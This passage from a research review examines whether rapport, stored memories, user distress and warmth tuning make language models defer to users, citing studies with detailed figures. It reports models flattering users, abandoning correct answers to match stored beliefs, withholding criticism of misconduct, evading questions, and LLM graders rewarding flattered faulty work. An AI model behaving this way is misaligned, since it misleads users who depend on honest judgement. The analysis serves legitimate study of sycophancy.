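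People react in much the same way when they see through a flatterer, so the parahuman view can accommodate this finding. It does make an average effect hard to interpret. Suppose praise raises compliance by 12 points in the 80% of conversations where the model misses the tactic, and lowers it by 13 points in the 20% where the model notices. The average effect is

0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 13 = 7 points

which is what the researchers observed for liking. These percentages are invented, but they show how a small average could conceal two fairly large effects in opposite directions.

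The praise also came right before a request the model should refuse, which made it look very much like a tactic. Praise looks much less suspicious when someone thanks a chatbot for a good recipe and later asks about a business plan, so experiments of this kind may underestimate the effect of ordinary praise.

If models were parahuman in a general way, other persuasion techniques that work on people should work on them too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried one in which a person asks for too much, is refused, and then asks for less. On a set of requests for critical opinions, the technique raised compliance in four of nine models and lowered it in three. The nine included all three models from the PNAS study, and none of those three showed the human effect. Jordan also found that a single neutral exchange before the request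 lowered compliance in every model. A friendly conversation may therefore have to offset a drop in compliance that comes from any prior conversation.

### Lasting colleagues and one-time strangers

A voting experiment comes closer to measuring deference because it tests whether a model gives up a stated preference. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *informational conformity*, which is following others because they may know better, from *normative conformity*, which is following them to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. To study normative conformity, the researchers used the question of whether a group should display an apple or a banana in a room, which has no correct answer.

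The researchers told six models that each was in a meeting with 19 other people. They assigned each model a private preference, such as the apple, and told it that a few of the others preferred the banana. The model then voted publicly. The researchers repeated each condition 120 times and counted how often the model voted with that group. They also swapped the fruits so that a general preference for bananas would not look like conformity.

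In one condition, the others were regular members of the model's team who had worked with it before and would keep doing so. In the other, they were temporary collaborators it had just met and would never work with again. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 all conformed clearly more often to the regular team members. GPT-5.1 stands out because making its vote public had not been enough to make it conform.

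The other two models could not show an effect. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with the others every time the ballot was public, so its conformity could not rise. Llama 3.1 8B didn't respond to any of the conditions, even when told that the others had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a stated relationship can change a model's choice, because the prompt contains no praise, the request is harmless, and the colleagues give no argument for the banana. But the description of the colleagues includes both past acquaintance and expected future contact, and either could produce the result. Only past acquaintance is a familiarity cue, while expected future contact gives the model a reason to avoid conflict whether or not the colleagues are friendly.

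Conformity also rose in five of the six models when the prompt said that the vote would count in a performance review. This suggests that future consequences could be enough to raise conformity without rapport. The mention of lasting colleagues may have worked in the same way, by making the vote seem more consequential.

There is also a good reason to give the colleagues' taste more weight, since they will presumably have to look at the fruit again after the temporary collaborators are gone. A considerate person with only a slight preference for apples might vote for the banana for that reason, without feeling any pressure. The colleagues are also fellow voters, so the experiment cannot show how a model would treat its own user.

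#### Looking inside the model

Bito and colleagues also examined whether the two kinds of conformity look different inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the model's internal activations just before it began its answer, then calculated how a change to the prompt altered them at each layer l of the network:

Δh(l) = h(l, with the condition) − h(l, without it)

They did this once for a public rather than a secret ballot, to represent normative conformity, and once for colleagues who knew more about the room, to represent informational conformity. They then compared the directions of the two changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

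The similarity was below zero in roughly the first 25 layers, so the two changes pointed in broadly different directions. It rose rapidly in the last five layers, which the researchers attribute to the final steps of producing an answer. They suggest that different internal processes may produce the same vote.

A simpler explanation is that the two changes involve different sentences. A sentence about a secret ballot and one about wall colour would probably alter the early layers differently even if neither sentence had anything to do with conformity. The analysis offers some support for a distinction between social pressure and information, but it cannot show that a relationship has an effect of its own because it never compares colleagues with strangers.

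### From compliance to judgement

Meincke's experiments measure only compliance, and Bito's measure votes on a matter of taste. There is less evidence about verdicts, such as whether the soup plan is ready for the bank, and it shows much smaller effects.

*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) added emotional phrases to feedback prompts about arguments, maths and poems. A language model then compared each reply with the reply to the plain prompt and scored how positive it was. Among the model-written phrases, scores ranged from 0.22, for insecurity in poems, to 0.73, for encouragement in maths. The paper treats a more positive reply as more sycophantic, but a reply may become more positive while still pointing out the same mistakes.

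Marking is a stricter test because an author's charm has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked LLM judges to give scores from 0 to 5 to maths solutions that contained deliberate errors. The researchers added persuasive sentences to some of the solutions, including flattery of the judge's expertise.

They report 24 comparisons, covering four judges on six sets of problems. By their count, flattery raised the score in 16 of them, by an average of 1.21%. For a faulty solution that would otherwise receive 3.5 out of 5, that is about 0.04 of a point. This average excludes the comparisons in which flattery failed. Across all 24, the reported changes average about 0.35%.

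GPT-4o gave the flattering solutions lower scores on five of the six sets, while the other three judges mostly gave them slightly higher scores. Appeals to the judge's own past assessments worked better than flattery, raising scores by an average of 3.55% where they succeeded. Appeals to pity usually lowered scores, so extra text alone does not explain the gains. The small effect of flattery is consistent with Gordon's finding that ingratiation does little to improve people's evaluations of performance.

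Even this small effect may not come from the compliment. In the example that Hwang and colleagues give, the author praises the judge's expertise, then expresses trust that the judge will recognise the reasoning behind the solution. The second part shows that the author thinks the solution is sound, so a judge that raises its mark may be deferring to that opinion, which the author could have expressed without flattery.

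## The case that shared history works through what it reveals about the user

A year of conversation reveals far more about a user than a compliment does, including what they believe, what they hope for and how they take criticism. This information may be the whole reason a long acquaintance changes a model's answers. If so, a list of the same facts would change the answers just as much, even without the friendliness that tends to come with a long acquaintance.

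Suppose the soup seller's memory profile records that they left a job to start the business and believe that good food companies always lose money at first. A model that reads this can work out which answer would please them. It might also take the belief as fact when judging the plan. It doesn't need anything like affection for the user to do either.

Products can add to the effect, because the software that inserts a user's profile may also instruct the model to tailor its answers to that profile. The model might then agree more with familiar users simply because it is following instructions.

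### Two weeks of real conversations

The study by Jain and colleagues is the fullest test of this idea with real users. For two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini as they normally would. Each student kept a single conversation going the whole time. These conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and covered subjects from budgeting to anime.

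The researchers then put new questions to five models. They chose ten AITA posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and they used ChatGPT to rewrite them as short, neutral questions that any student might ask. In one, a cancelled flight strands the user and a friend in France for 17 hours. Only the user has a visa, so the user goes to a hotel and leaves the friend at the airport. Each question ended with some version of "Was I wrong?"

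The models answered with no context, with a participant's real conversation history, with a memory profile of at most 20 sentences distilled from that history, or with unrelated synthetic chat. The researchers made the synthetic chat by joining ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks until it was as long as the real history.

GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault at all. Claude's answer, for example, did not count as sycophantic because it said that the friend's feelings were understandable and that the user could have stayed for part of the time.

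The table gives each model's rate of sycophantic answers without context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of context. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Synthetic chat | Real history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (n.s.) | +2 (n.s.) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
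| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (n.s.) | +3 (n.s.) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (n.s.) |

The results for memory profiles are the best evidence here for the information view. In three models, a profile of 20 sentences or fewer had a much larger effect than the full conversation behind it, so length cannot explain the difference. A short personality summary also leaves out most of the jokes and thanks, so if friendly exchanges caused the effect in these models, the full conversation should have had the larger effect.

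However, the prompt with the profile also told the model to extract the user's key personality traits and use them in its response, while the real histories came with no such instruction. Jain and colleagues suspect that instructions to personalise may matter more than the user context itself. They did not test the instruction with an empty profile or with somebody else's, so Gemini's 45 points are the combined effect of the profile and the instruction to use it.

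### Subtracting the unrelated chat

The synthetic chat contained no facts about the user and no relationship, but it still made three of the models more agreeable. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. To estimate what the content of a real history adds, we can subtract one change from the other:

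remainder = change with real history − change with synthetic chat

This leaves about 3 points for Gemini (12 − 9), 10 for Llama (25 − 15), 3 for Claude and −1 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 has the largest remainder, 14 points, although neither real history nor a profile changed its answers significantly. Unrelated chat made GPT 5.1 stricter, but a real history of the same length did not.

The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. For someone deciding whether to ask for advice in a new chat or an old one, the relevant comparison is between real history and no context, and for GPT 5.1 the difference is small. Finding out what the shared past contributes requires comparing real history with other text of the same length.

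All these remainders are rough. Llama gave gibberish answers with many of the long contexts, so the researchers excluded 55% of its synthetic contexts and 38% of its real ones. Its 10-point difference therefore comes from comparing the real histories of 23 participants with synthetic chat matched to only 17.

Gemini's remainder may be even smaller than 3 points. The published figure for real history applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression has separate terms for those groups. The figure for synthetic chat is a plain average. Half the participants were men, 45% were liberals and 16% were both, and weighting the regression terms by those shares gives an average effect of real history of

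11.7 − 3.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 ≈ 10 points

This leaves a remainder of about 1 point, well within the margin of error. The same correction reduces GPT 5.1's remainder from 14 points to about 11.

Even a precise remainder would not isolate the effect of information about the user, because the real histories also contained rapport cues and earlier advice. The researchers' topic analysis found casual greetings in the conversations of 24 participants, and participants may have welcomed some of the advice.

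One of the study's results counts against the information view, at least for personal advice. Participants rated how accurately Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini could describe their personalities from the conversation. More accurate descriptions were not associated with significantly more agreement. Jain and colleagues conclude that the presence and type of context matter more than what it reveals about the user.

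A defender of the information view could reply that personality is the wrong thing to measure. A student's methodical nature does not show whether they feel guilty about the hotel. A model could also respond based on wrong inferences about the user, so the accuracy of those inferences would not predict whether it agrees with the user.

### Mirroring a user's politics

Information about the user had a clearer effect when it was relevant to the question. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Participants saw an answer written with their history and one written without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own views.

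History alone made no significant difference to these ratings, with average changes of +0.18 for Claude and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini. But mirroring was higher when the model inferred the participant's politics more accurately. Participants rated that accuracy on a five-step scale, and each step up went with an increase in mirroring of 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess is two steps above no guess, so the increase would be about 0.4 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

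Friendliness alone can't easily explain this. If friendliness were the cause, two weeks of pleasant talk about recipes should also have changed the political answers, whether or not it revealed anything about the user's politics. But the researchers did not control how much each participant revealed, and people who discuss politics with a chatbot may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings.

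### When a stored belief bears on the question

The soup seller's belief about early losses is directly relevant to whether the plan is ready for the bank. Several newer benchmarks test this kind of case. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 200 questions that called for objective answers, along with lists of stored memories about the user. A model fails if it defers to a stored belief, for example by recommending mounted animals for a lodge because the user considers taxidermy honourable. The median failure rate was 97.8%, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59% of the questions.

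Those rates do not measure how often memory causes deference in ordinary use, because the researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts at every question and counted a failure if any of the three answers failed. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the time.

The benchmark's control experiments are more informative. When five models answered the same questions without memories, their average failure rate was only about 30%. The judge still received the memories, so it may have marked some answers as deferential when they matched the user's beliefs only by coincidence. The true rate without memories could therefore be lower, which would make the effect of memory larger.

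In another control, the researchers took 50 of the questions and replaced each user's memories with those from a different test case. Failure rates across models fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The models still received a list of personal facts, so most of the original effect seems to depend on what those facts were. But part of the drop may occur simply because a judge looking for deference to stored beliefs will find less of it when those beliefs are unrelated to the question.

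Pulipaka and colleagues also used a separate model to filter out memories it classified as irrelevant. This barely changed the average rate of sycophancy, which makes sense if relevant beliefs are the cause, since the filter would let them through.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, turned user profiles and retrieved memories on and off separately in 13 models. The memories were related to the questions but did not directly answer them. On average, profiles and memories worsened the models' sycophancy results by 61.7%.

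Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on claims that called for correction or caution. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the claim raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while long, generic analytical text slightly lowered it.

Personal context may therefore make models somewhat more agreeable in general, and much more so when it includes the user's belief about the matter at hand. PersistBench selected memories that were good at causing failures, so specific beliefs would naturally look important in its results.

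The effect of another person's conversation is consistent with the information view. A model cannot detect that the history belongs to someone else, so it may treat that history as information about the current user. But the conversation could also have contained friendly exchanges, which might have had their own effect.

### What memory systems leave out

A memory system can also change a model's answer by storing the user's opinion without the assistant's reply. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST to study this. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a scientific misconception or a dubious moral view and the assistant kindly corrected it. They then asked a model a multiple-choice question for which the user's belief suggested the wrong answer.

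The model received either the full conversation or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The researchers measured how often it abandoned a correct answer for the one that the user's belief favoured:

Sycophancy = P(answer favoured by the user's belief | correct answer without any context)

On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases when given the full conversation and 40.2% when given notes from a system called Mem0. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 16.2% to 69.8%. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where Claude's rate rose from 3.0% to 6.8%.

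Mem0's notes for the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens, leaving little room for small talk. They mostly contained the user's claims and left out the assistant's corrections. Sycophancy with Mem0 was nearly the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With the full conversation, the rates were 15.5% and 5.3%. When the user had admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

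The comparison between supportive and critical assistants doesn't isolate rapport, because the supportive assistant also endorsed the mistaken belief. The higher rate after a supportive conversation could come from that agreement rather than from friendliness.

Bensal and colleagues also varied how they presented the same text. On the moral questions, the sycophancy rate with the notes was 31.2% under the usual memory prompt and 20.0% when they were presented as chat history. With the full conversation, it was 21.4% under the memory prompt and 12.6% under a minimal one. Both content and presentation therefore affect sycophancy, which makes it more likely that the instruction contributed to the large effect of Jain's profiles.

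The models also followed users' correct beliefs. When the user was right, Mem0's notes changed 86.7% of initially wrong answers to moral questions into right ones. A stored opinion seems to influence the models strongly whether or not it is true.

The large effect on moral questions may also occur because the model treats a note about the user's values as a request for an answer based on them. When the researchers warned the model that memories might contain misconceptions and told it to judge as a neutral observer, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 41.0% to 26.5%. This misunderstanding may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

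Replacing the notes with a short prose summary of what both sides had said worked better, reducing sycophancy on the moral questions to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%, so the improvement did not come from forgetting the user. The summaries were about as compressed as ordinary memory notes, so extra text does not explain it either. But the researchers had no method for updating the summaries, and they expect summaries of long histories to accumulate contradictions.

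A note that the soup seller expects early losses might encourage the model to approve the plan. A summary would also include the model's earlier point that every bowl loses a dollar, giving the model a very different record of the same relationship.

### When knowing the user makes a model less deferential

Information about a user can also help a model identify what is wrong with their question. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested this with nine models. They wrote short descriptions of imaginary users, with random combinations of traits such as age, education and personality, and added them to prompts without instructions on how to use them. An LLM judge then compared each personalised answer with a generic answer to the same prompt, so 50% means no difference.

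On requests for personal advice, the judge rated the personalised answer more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more tentative in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. The personalised answers sounded gentler but did more to challenge how the user saw the problem. If a model had been told that the soup seller tended to act on impulse, it might similarly question whether they should seek a loan at all.

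On AITA posts, personalised answers were again more validating and more tentative, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. They also assigned the user about as much responsibility as the generic answers did. In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of comparisons.

Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the model's role. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, while a debating partner may use them to find common ground. This is plausible, but they had not expected the advice result, so their explanation needs further testing.

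The debate result is also weaker evidence of deference than it seems. The judge measured openness by looking for tentative language, questions and acknowledgements, all of which a model can use without changing its position. In ten-round debates with one model, describing the user to the model did not significantly increase how often it abandoned its position. The model did so more often only when the user's replies drew heavily on personal experience, and those replies may have contained new arguments. On law and philosophy questions with known answers, the descriptions did not consistently make models more likely to accept a user's wrong answer.

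One result directly supports the idea that models infer what a user wants to hear. Another model rated, on a five-point scale, how much each imaginary user would prefer validation to directness. Each point towards validation raised the odds of a more open answer in the debates by about 77%. Neutral text of similar length had no effect in the one model tested, but one or two sentences of demographic facts did.

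The AITA result also differs from that of Jain and colleagues, who found that memory profiles made three models much less likely to find fault with the user. Jain's team told the models to use the profile, while Kelley and Riedl gave no such instruction. The studies also used different models and measures, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the instruction matters.

### Facts without friendship

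These experiments give good evidence that information about a user can change a model's answers without any friendliness, even if that information is only a 47-token note or a description of a random stranger. They give much less evidence that friendliness adds nothing, because none of them varied friendliness while holding the stored facts constant. Jain's real histories contained both facts and rapport cues, and the imaginary users in Kelley and Riedl's study had no relationship with the model. Stored profiles can also record a user's emotional state, which may separately affect the model's answers.

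A rapport cue can itself be information about what the user wants. If the soup seller's profile says that they think of the model as a close friend, the model may infer that they want encouragement and become more agreeable for that reason. If that inference is responsible, adding a note that the user wants blunt criticism from friends should reverse the effect. If the model still became more agreeable, the result would be harder to explain under the information view.

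## The case that distress and a warm persona matter more than closeness

People who talk to a chatbot for a year will probably tell it about some bad days, and it will probably reply in a comforting tone. Either the distress or the tone could make the model more deferential, even if the relationship has no effect. On this view, a model defers to the soup seller because they seem fragile, or because its developer trained it to sound like a caring friend. A year of acquaintance would then not make a model with a plain style more deferential to a cheerful seller.

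Distress, like a rapport cue, appears in the prompt. Warmth is a feature of the model's replies, and a developer can build it in before anyone uses the model. Even so, warmth could explain an effect of rapport if friendly messages lead the model to reply more warmly and the warmer style then makes its judgments less critical.

### Training a model to be warm

The main evidence on warmth comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. They used *warmth tuning*, further training that makes a model's replies warmer and more empathetic. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o itself, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes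 of Llama.

The researchers compared each warm model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical problems. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth tuning raised error rates by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase, after adjusting for task and model, was 7.43 points. The increases of 10 to 30 points cited in the abstract are well above this average.

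Most of these extra errors are not deference, because the user had expressed no opinion for the model to defer to. To measure deference, Ibrahim and colleagues also had the user suggest a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

Part of that gap existed before the user mentioned London. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) measured a gap of 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and 11.0 points when the user stated one, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the study with more detailed tables. Warmth tuning therefore increased deference by about 3.4 points, and the rest of the gap is a general loss of accuracy.

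The researchers checked several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

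The most important check was a *cold-tuned* control, in which the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so training on those conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

They also used the system prompt to ask three models to be warm, without training them. The effects were smaller and less consistent. In the earlier version's tables, which cover two of the models, the warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 4 points but raised the larger Llama's by about 4.

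Those tables show a more consistent effect on deference. A stated wrong belief lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.4 points without the warm prompt and by 10.4 with it. For Qwen, the drop grew from 3.8 points to 9.0. So the warm prompt made both models about 4 or 5 points more susceptible to the user's belief, even though it improved one model's accuracy overall.

#### Is the training data to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the damage attributed to warmth comes mostly from the training data. Real chat logs differ from the short factual questions in the tests, so training on logs of any tone could make a model worse at those questions.

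To check this, they trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using one version with the original replies and another with the replies rewritten to be warm. On a maths test, Llama lost 14 points after training on the original replies and gained 2 after training on the warm ones. DeepSeek lost 27 points after the original replies and 23 after the warm ones, while Qwen gained 1 point after the original replies and lost 3 after the warm ones. So two of the three models did better at maths after training on the warm replies than on the original ones.

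Warm training also made little difference to sycophancy. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek gave non-sycophantic answers 4.2%, 4.1% and 2.1% of the time after training on the original replies, and 3.6%, 4.4% and 3.0% of the time after warm training. But this test could hardly have detected a harmful effect, because the models gave non-sycophantic answers only 3.7% to 6.4% of the time before either kind of training.

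The two studies seem to disagree about whether these conversations are harmful in themselves. Model size and the amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used only small models and about ten times as many conversations as the Nature study. In the Nature study, the smallest model was the one that lost general knowledge.

Neither control isolates warmth perfectly. The cold replies in the Nature study were concise and direct as well as unemotional, and directness might improve accuracy by itself, so the study may overstate the effect of warmth. The comparison by Shi and colleagues may understate it, because the warm replies went through a rewriting step that the original replies did not, which could have fixed some of their faults.

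One of Shi's other experiments suggests that warmth does have a downside when a model uses it everywhere. The researchers built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the subject: warm for emotional support, professional for medical questions and firm where the user might be seeking agreement.

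They then tested whether models under pressure would contradict what they otherwise stated as true. The versions with varied tone scored higher for honesty than the uniformly warm ones, at 42% versus 27% for Llama, 51% versus 22% for Qwen and 62% versus 55% for DeepSeek. Some of this advantage may come from the firm replies, which gave the models direct practice in disagreeing.

### What the closeness result means

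Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether warmth tuning did more damage when the user revealed something personal, by placing a short statement before the question. Some statements expressed sadness, anger or happiness. Others expressed closeness to the model or admiration for its expertise, treated it as a subordinate, or described the stakes.

Sadness widened the gap in errors between warm and original models from 7.43 to 11.9 points, while admiration narrowed it to 5.24. Closeness did not significantly change the gap.

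This looks like strong support for the view that distress matters and closeness does not. But the result concerns a difference between two models:

gap = errors of the warm model − errors of the original model

If a statement of closeness raised both models' error rates by 10 points, the gap between them would not change. The null result therefore means that closeness did not clearly make warmth tuning more harmful. It leaves open whether closeness affects an ordinary model.

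The null result also doesn't seem to cover deference. Its analysis used 160,454 of the study's 439,960 answers, which matches the number of questions in which the user stated no belief. The same applies to the 11.9-point gap for sadness, so that gap shows that warm models make more mistakes with sad users, not that they defer to them more.

The tables in the earlier version allow a more direct test because they list each model's accuracy with each kind of statement. The table below shows by how many percentage points each added statement increased the error rate, averaged over the five models. It uses only questions in which the user stated a wrong belief.

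| Statement added | Original models | Warm models |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | +2.2 | +4.7 |
| Happiness | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Sadness | +0.7 | +6.8 |
| Admiration | 0.0 | +1.4 |
| Anger | 0.0 | +3.0 |

In the original models, closeness had a larger effect than sadness, contrary to the distress view's prediction. Closeness raised errors in all five models, by between 1.0 point (GPT-4o) and 4.2 points (the larger Llama). When the user stated no belief, it raised errors by only 0.9 points on average, so more than half of the 2.2-point effect appears to involve the belief.

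Sadness had the largest average effect on the warm models, but mostly because of Qwen (16.4 points) and the smaller Llama (10.1 points). In the other three warm models, closeness raised errors more than sadness did.

The differences are small, and the published analysis does not test whether they are statistically significant. The five original models answered the same questions with the same added statements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be. The statements also made the prompts longer, but length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the sadness statements were about as long as the closeness statements and had less effect on the original models.

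The wording of the closeness statements is a bigger problem. There were only five, and one was that the model understands the user "without judgment". A model could reasonably interpret that as a request for acceptance. The effect would then come from information about what the user wants to hear rather than from closeness.

The study's closest test of compliments was its admiration statements, which on average had no effect on how often the original models accepted a wrong belief. These statements praised the model's knowledge, which might encourage it to answer like an expert. Praise for being kind or supportive could have a different effect.

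The detailed tables also include a strange reply from the warm version of GPT-4o. The user asked which war without US participation had the most casualties. The model first said how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing with it. It then named the Second World War and said that the United States had played a significant role in it.

### The same story from a stranger and from the user

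Factual questions don't show how a model handles a user's own conduct, which is where a distressed person may most want reassurance. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* tests this by comparing each model's responses to the same post presented in two ways. Li and colleagues first asked seven models to evaluate "the narrator's actions" in 200 AITA posts, using five different wordings, and took the majority verdict as the model's independent view. They then sent each post again as an ordinary message from the user, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the reply implied any wrongdoing.

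In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone who was unpleasant to people at college. The juror keeps quiet and pushes the others to convict, and the defendant gets 18 years. When asked about the narrator, one model called the juror's conduct highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the user told the same story as their own, the model replied that it must have been a surprising experience and only gently mentioned that jurors are expected to be impartial. When the prompt added that the user had been feeling sad, the model replied that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction.

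Models often withheld criticism in this way. In 27.7% of the posts where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found the narrator at fault, it no longer did so when replying to the user. The figure was 46.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, and the other models fell in between. The reverse change was much rarer, and Claude never made it.

The same model judged the same act both times, so leniency cannot explain this gap the way it can explain a gap between models and Reddit users.

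However, only the third-party prompt includes a request for an evaluation. The user's message contains just the post, so a model might leave out its verdict on the juror because nobody asked for one. Some of the 27.7% to 46.3% of criticism that models withheld may be missing for this reason. To isolate the effect of addressing the person responsible, the researchers would have needed to ask for an evaluation in both versions.

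#### Adding an emotion

The emotion tests avoid this problem because the user tells the story in every condition. The researchers added a line to the system prompt saying the user had recently been feeling one of seven emotions, then compared the replies with those to the post alone.

On average, loneliness increased the rate of withheld criticism by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Models already withheld some criticism when the user told the story, and these increases are in addition to that. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, with increases of 17.1 to 25.0 points depending on the emotion. Llama and Claude changed least.

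The distress view doesn't easily explain the effect of joy. A joyful user doesn't seem vulnerable, yet joy had about 60% as much effect as loneliness. Perhaps models are less likely to say things that would spoil a good mood. That would fit the Nature study, in which happiness affected the original models more than sadness did.

But the cause might not be emotion, since any remark about the user could make the exchange more personal and lead the model to comment on the person instead of the act. Li and colleagues used a control with no added statement and did not test a neutral fact, such as the user having recently repainted the kitchen.

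If we assume joy has no emotional effect, its 7.8 points are the effect of adding any personal detail. Loneliness would then account for only 5.1 points (12.9 − 7.8), and distress for 2.5. If joy does have an emotional effect, these figures are too low. Testing a neutral personal detail would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

#### Who mentions the emotion

How the model learns about the user's emotion also matters. In a second version of the experiment, the user mentioned the emotion in an earlier message, and the model replied before receiving the post. The overall pattern was similar, but Claude reacted much more strongly than when the system prompt described the user's emotions, which had changed its behavior little. When the user disclosed distress, Claude's rate of withholding criticism was 16 percentage points higher than with the post alone.

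Li and colleagues suggest that Claude is more sensitive to what people say directly than to background descriptions. Another possibility is that Claude was influenced by its own previous reply. The system-prompt version contained only a fact about the user, while the conversation also contained Claude's response to a person in distress. If that response was sympathetic, Claude might have kept the same tone and said less about the user's faults.

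When a user discloses distress, the model's first reply may be warmer, and that reply then becomes part of the prompt for the next one. Distress could therefore affect later replies much as a warm persona does. Researchers could test this by keeping the user's disclosure but replacing the model's sympathetic reply with a brief, neutral acknowledgement.

The difference matters for products that remember their users. A memory profile stating that the soup seller has been lonely resembles the system-prompt version, while a long conversation about loneliness resembles the other version. Claude's results suggest that a model could pass a test of one version and do badly on the other.

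### Avoiding the question

Models that withhold criticism don't always agree with the user. Li and colleagues also tested models on 400 posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions, and sorted the replies into agreement, partial agreement, disagreement and no clear position. A model that disagreed with an opinion from an anonymous stranger rarely endorsed the same opinion from a distressed user, and more often took no position.

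The largest change was in GPT-4o. Among the opinions it had originally disagreed with, anger increased its rate of non-committal replies by 63.2 percentage points and distress increased it by 57.9. But GPT-4o had disagreed with only 9.6% of the posts, or 38 posts, so the 63.2-point increase represents about 24 posts.

Positive emotions had a more mixed effect. When a model had partly agreed with an opinion, happier users tended to get both more full agreement and more non-committal replies. Negative emotions generally reduced full agreement but also increased evasion, so distressed users were less likely to hear what was wrong with their opinion.

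Li and colleagues call this *evasive sycophancy* and describe several forms of it. A model may discuss only the least controversial part of a post. For example, when a user accused political groups of hypocrisy, some models replied that online discussions can become heated. Others restated the opinion and called it complex, shifted to the user's feelings, or asked an open-ended question.

A distressed soup seller might share a business plan without realizing that it loses a dollar on every bowl. The model might reply that starting a business takes courage and that rest is important, and could then ask what first drew them to soup. This reply doesn't endorse the plan, but it also doesn't mention the loss, so a test that counts only agreement would miss the problem.

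Whether evasion counts as deference depends on what the user asked. If the seller asked whether the plan was ready for the bank, leaving out the answer would spare them unwelcome news even though there was no new evidence about the plan. But someone who posts an opinion and mentions distress may not want a debate, and a considerate friend might also talk about the distress first. The researchers examined only one reply to each post, so they could not see whether the models would have offered criticism later or when asked directly.

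The replies also became gentler in ways that need not affect the verdict. They expressed more empathy in all 49 combinations of emotion and model, and hedged significantly more in 35. The researchers tried to exclude such changes by telling the judge to ignore tone when assessing the AITA replies. *SyPS* (2026), a benchmark of how social cues in a prompt affect sycophancy, similarly allows the tone to change with the user's emotions but requires the core judgement to stay the same.

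### Distress with the facts held constant

A distressed user usually writes more than a calm one, so the extra conversation might cause some of these effects. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tried to separate the effect of distress from that of extra conversation. They gave six commercial models three risky plans, one of which resembles the soup plan. In that one, a 32-year-old has run an online shop for three months and made a profit in only one of them, about $370. The shop owner wants to quit their job and take out a loan to expand.

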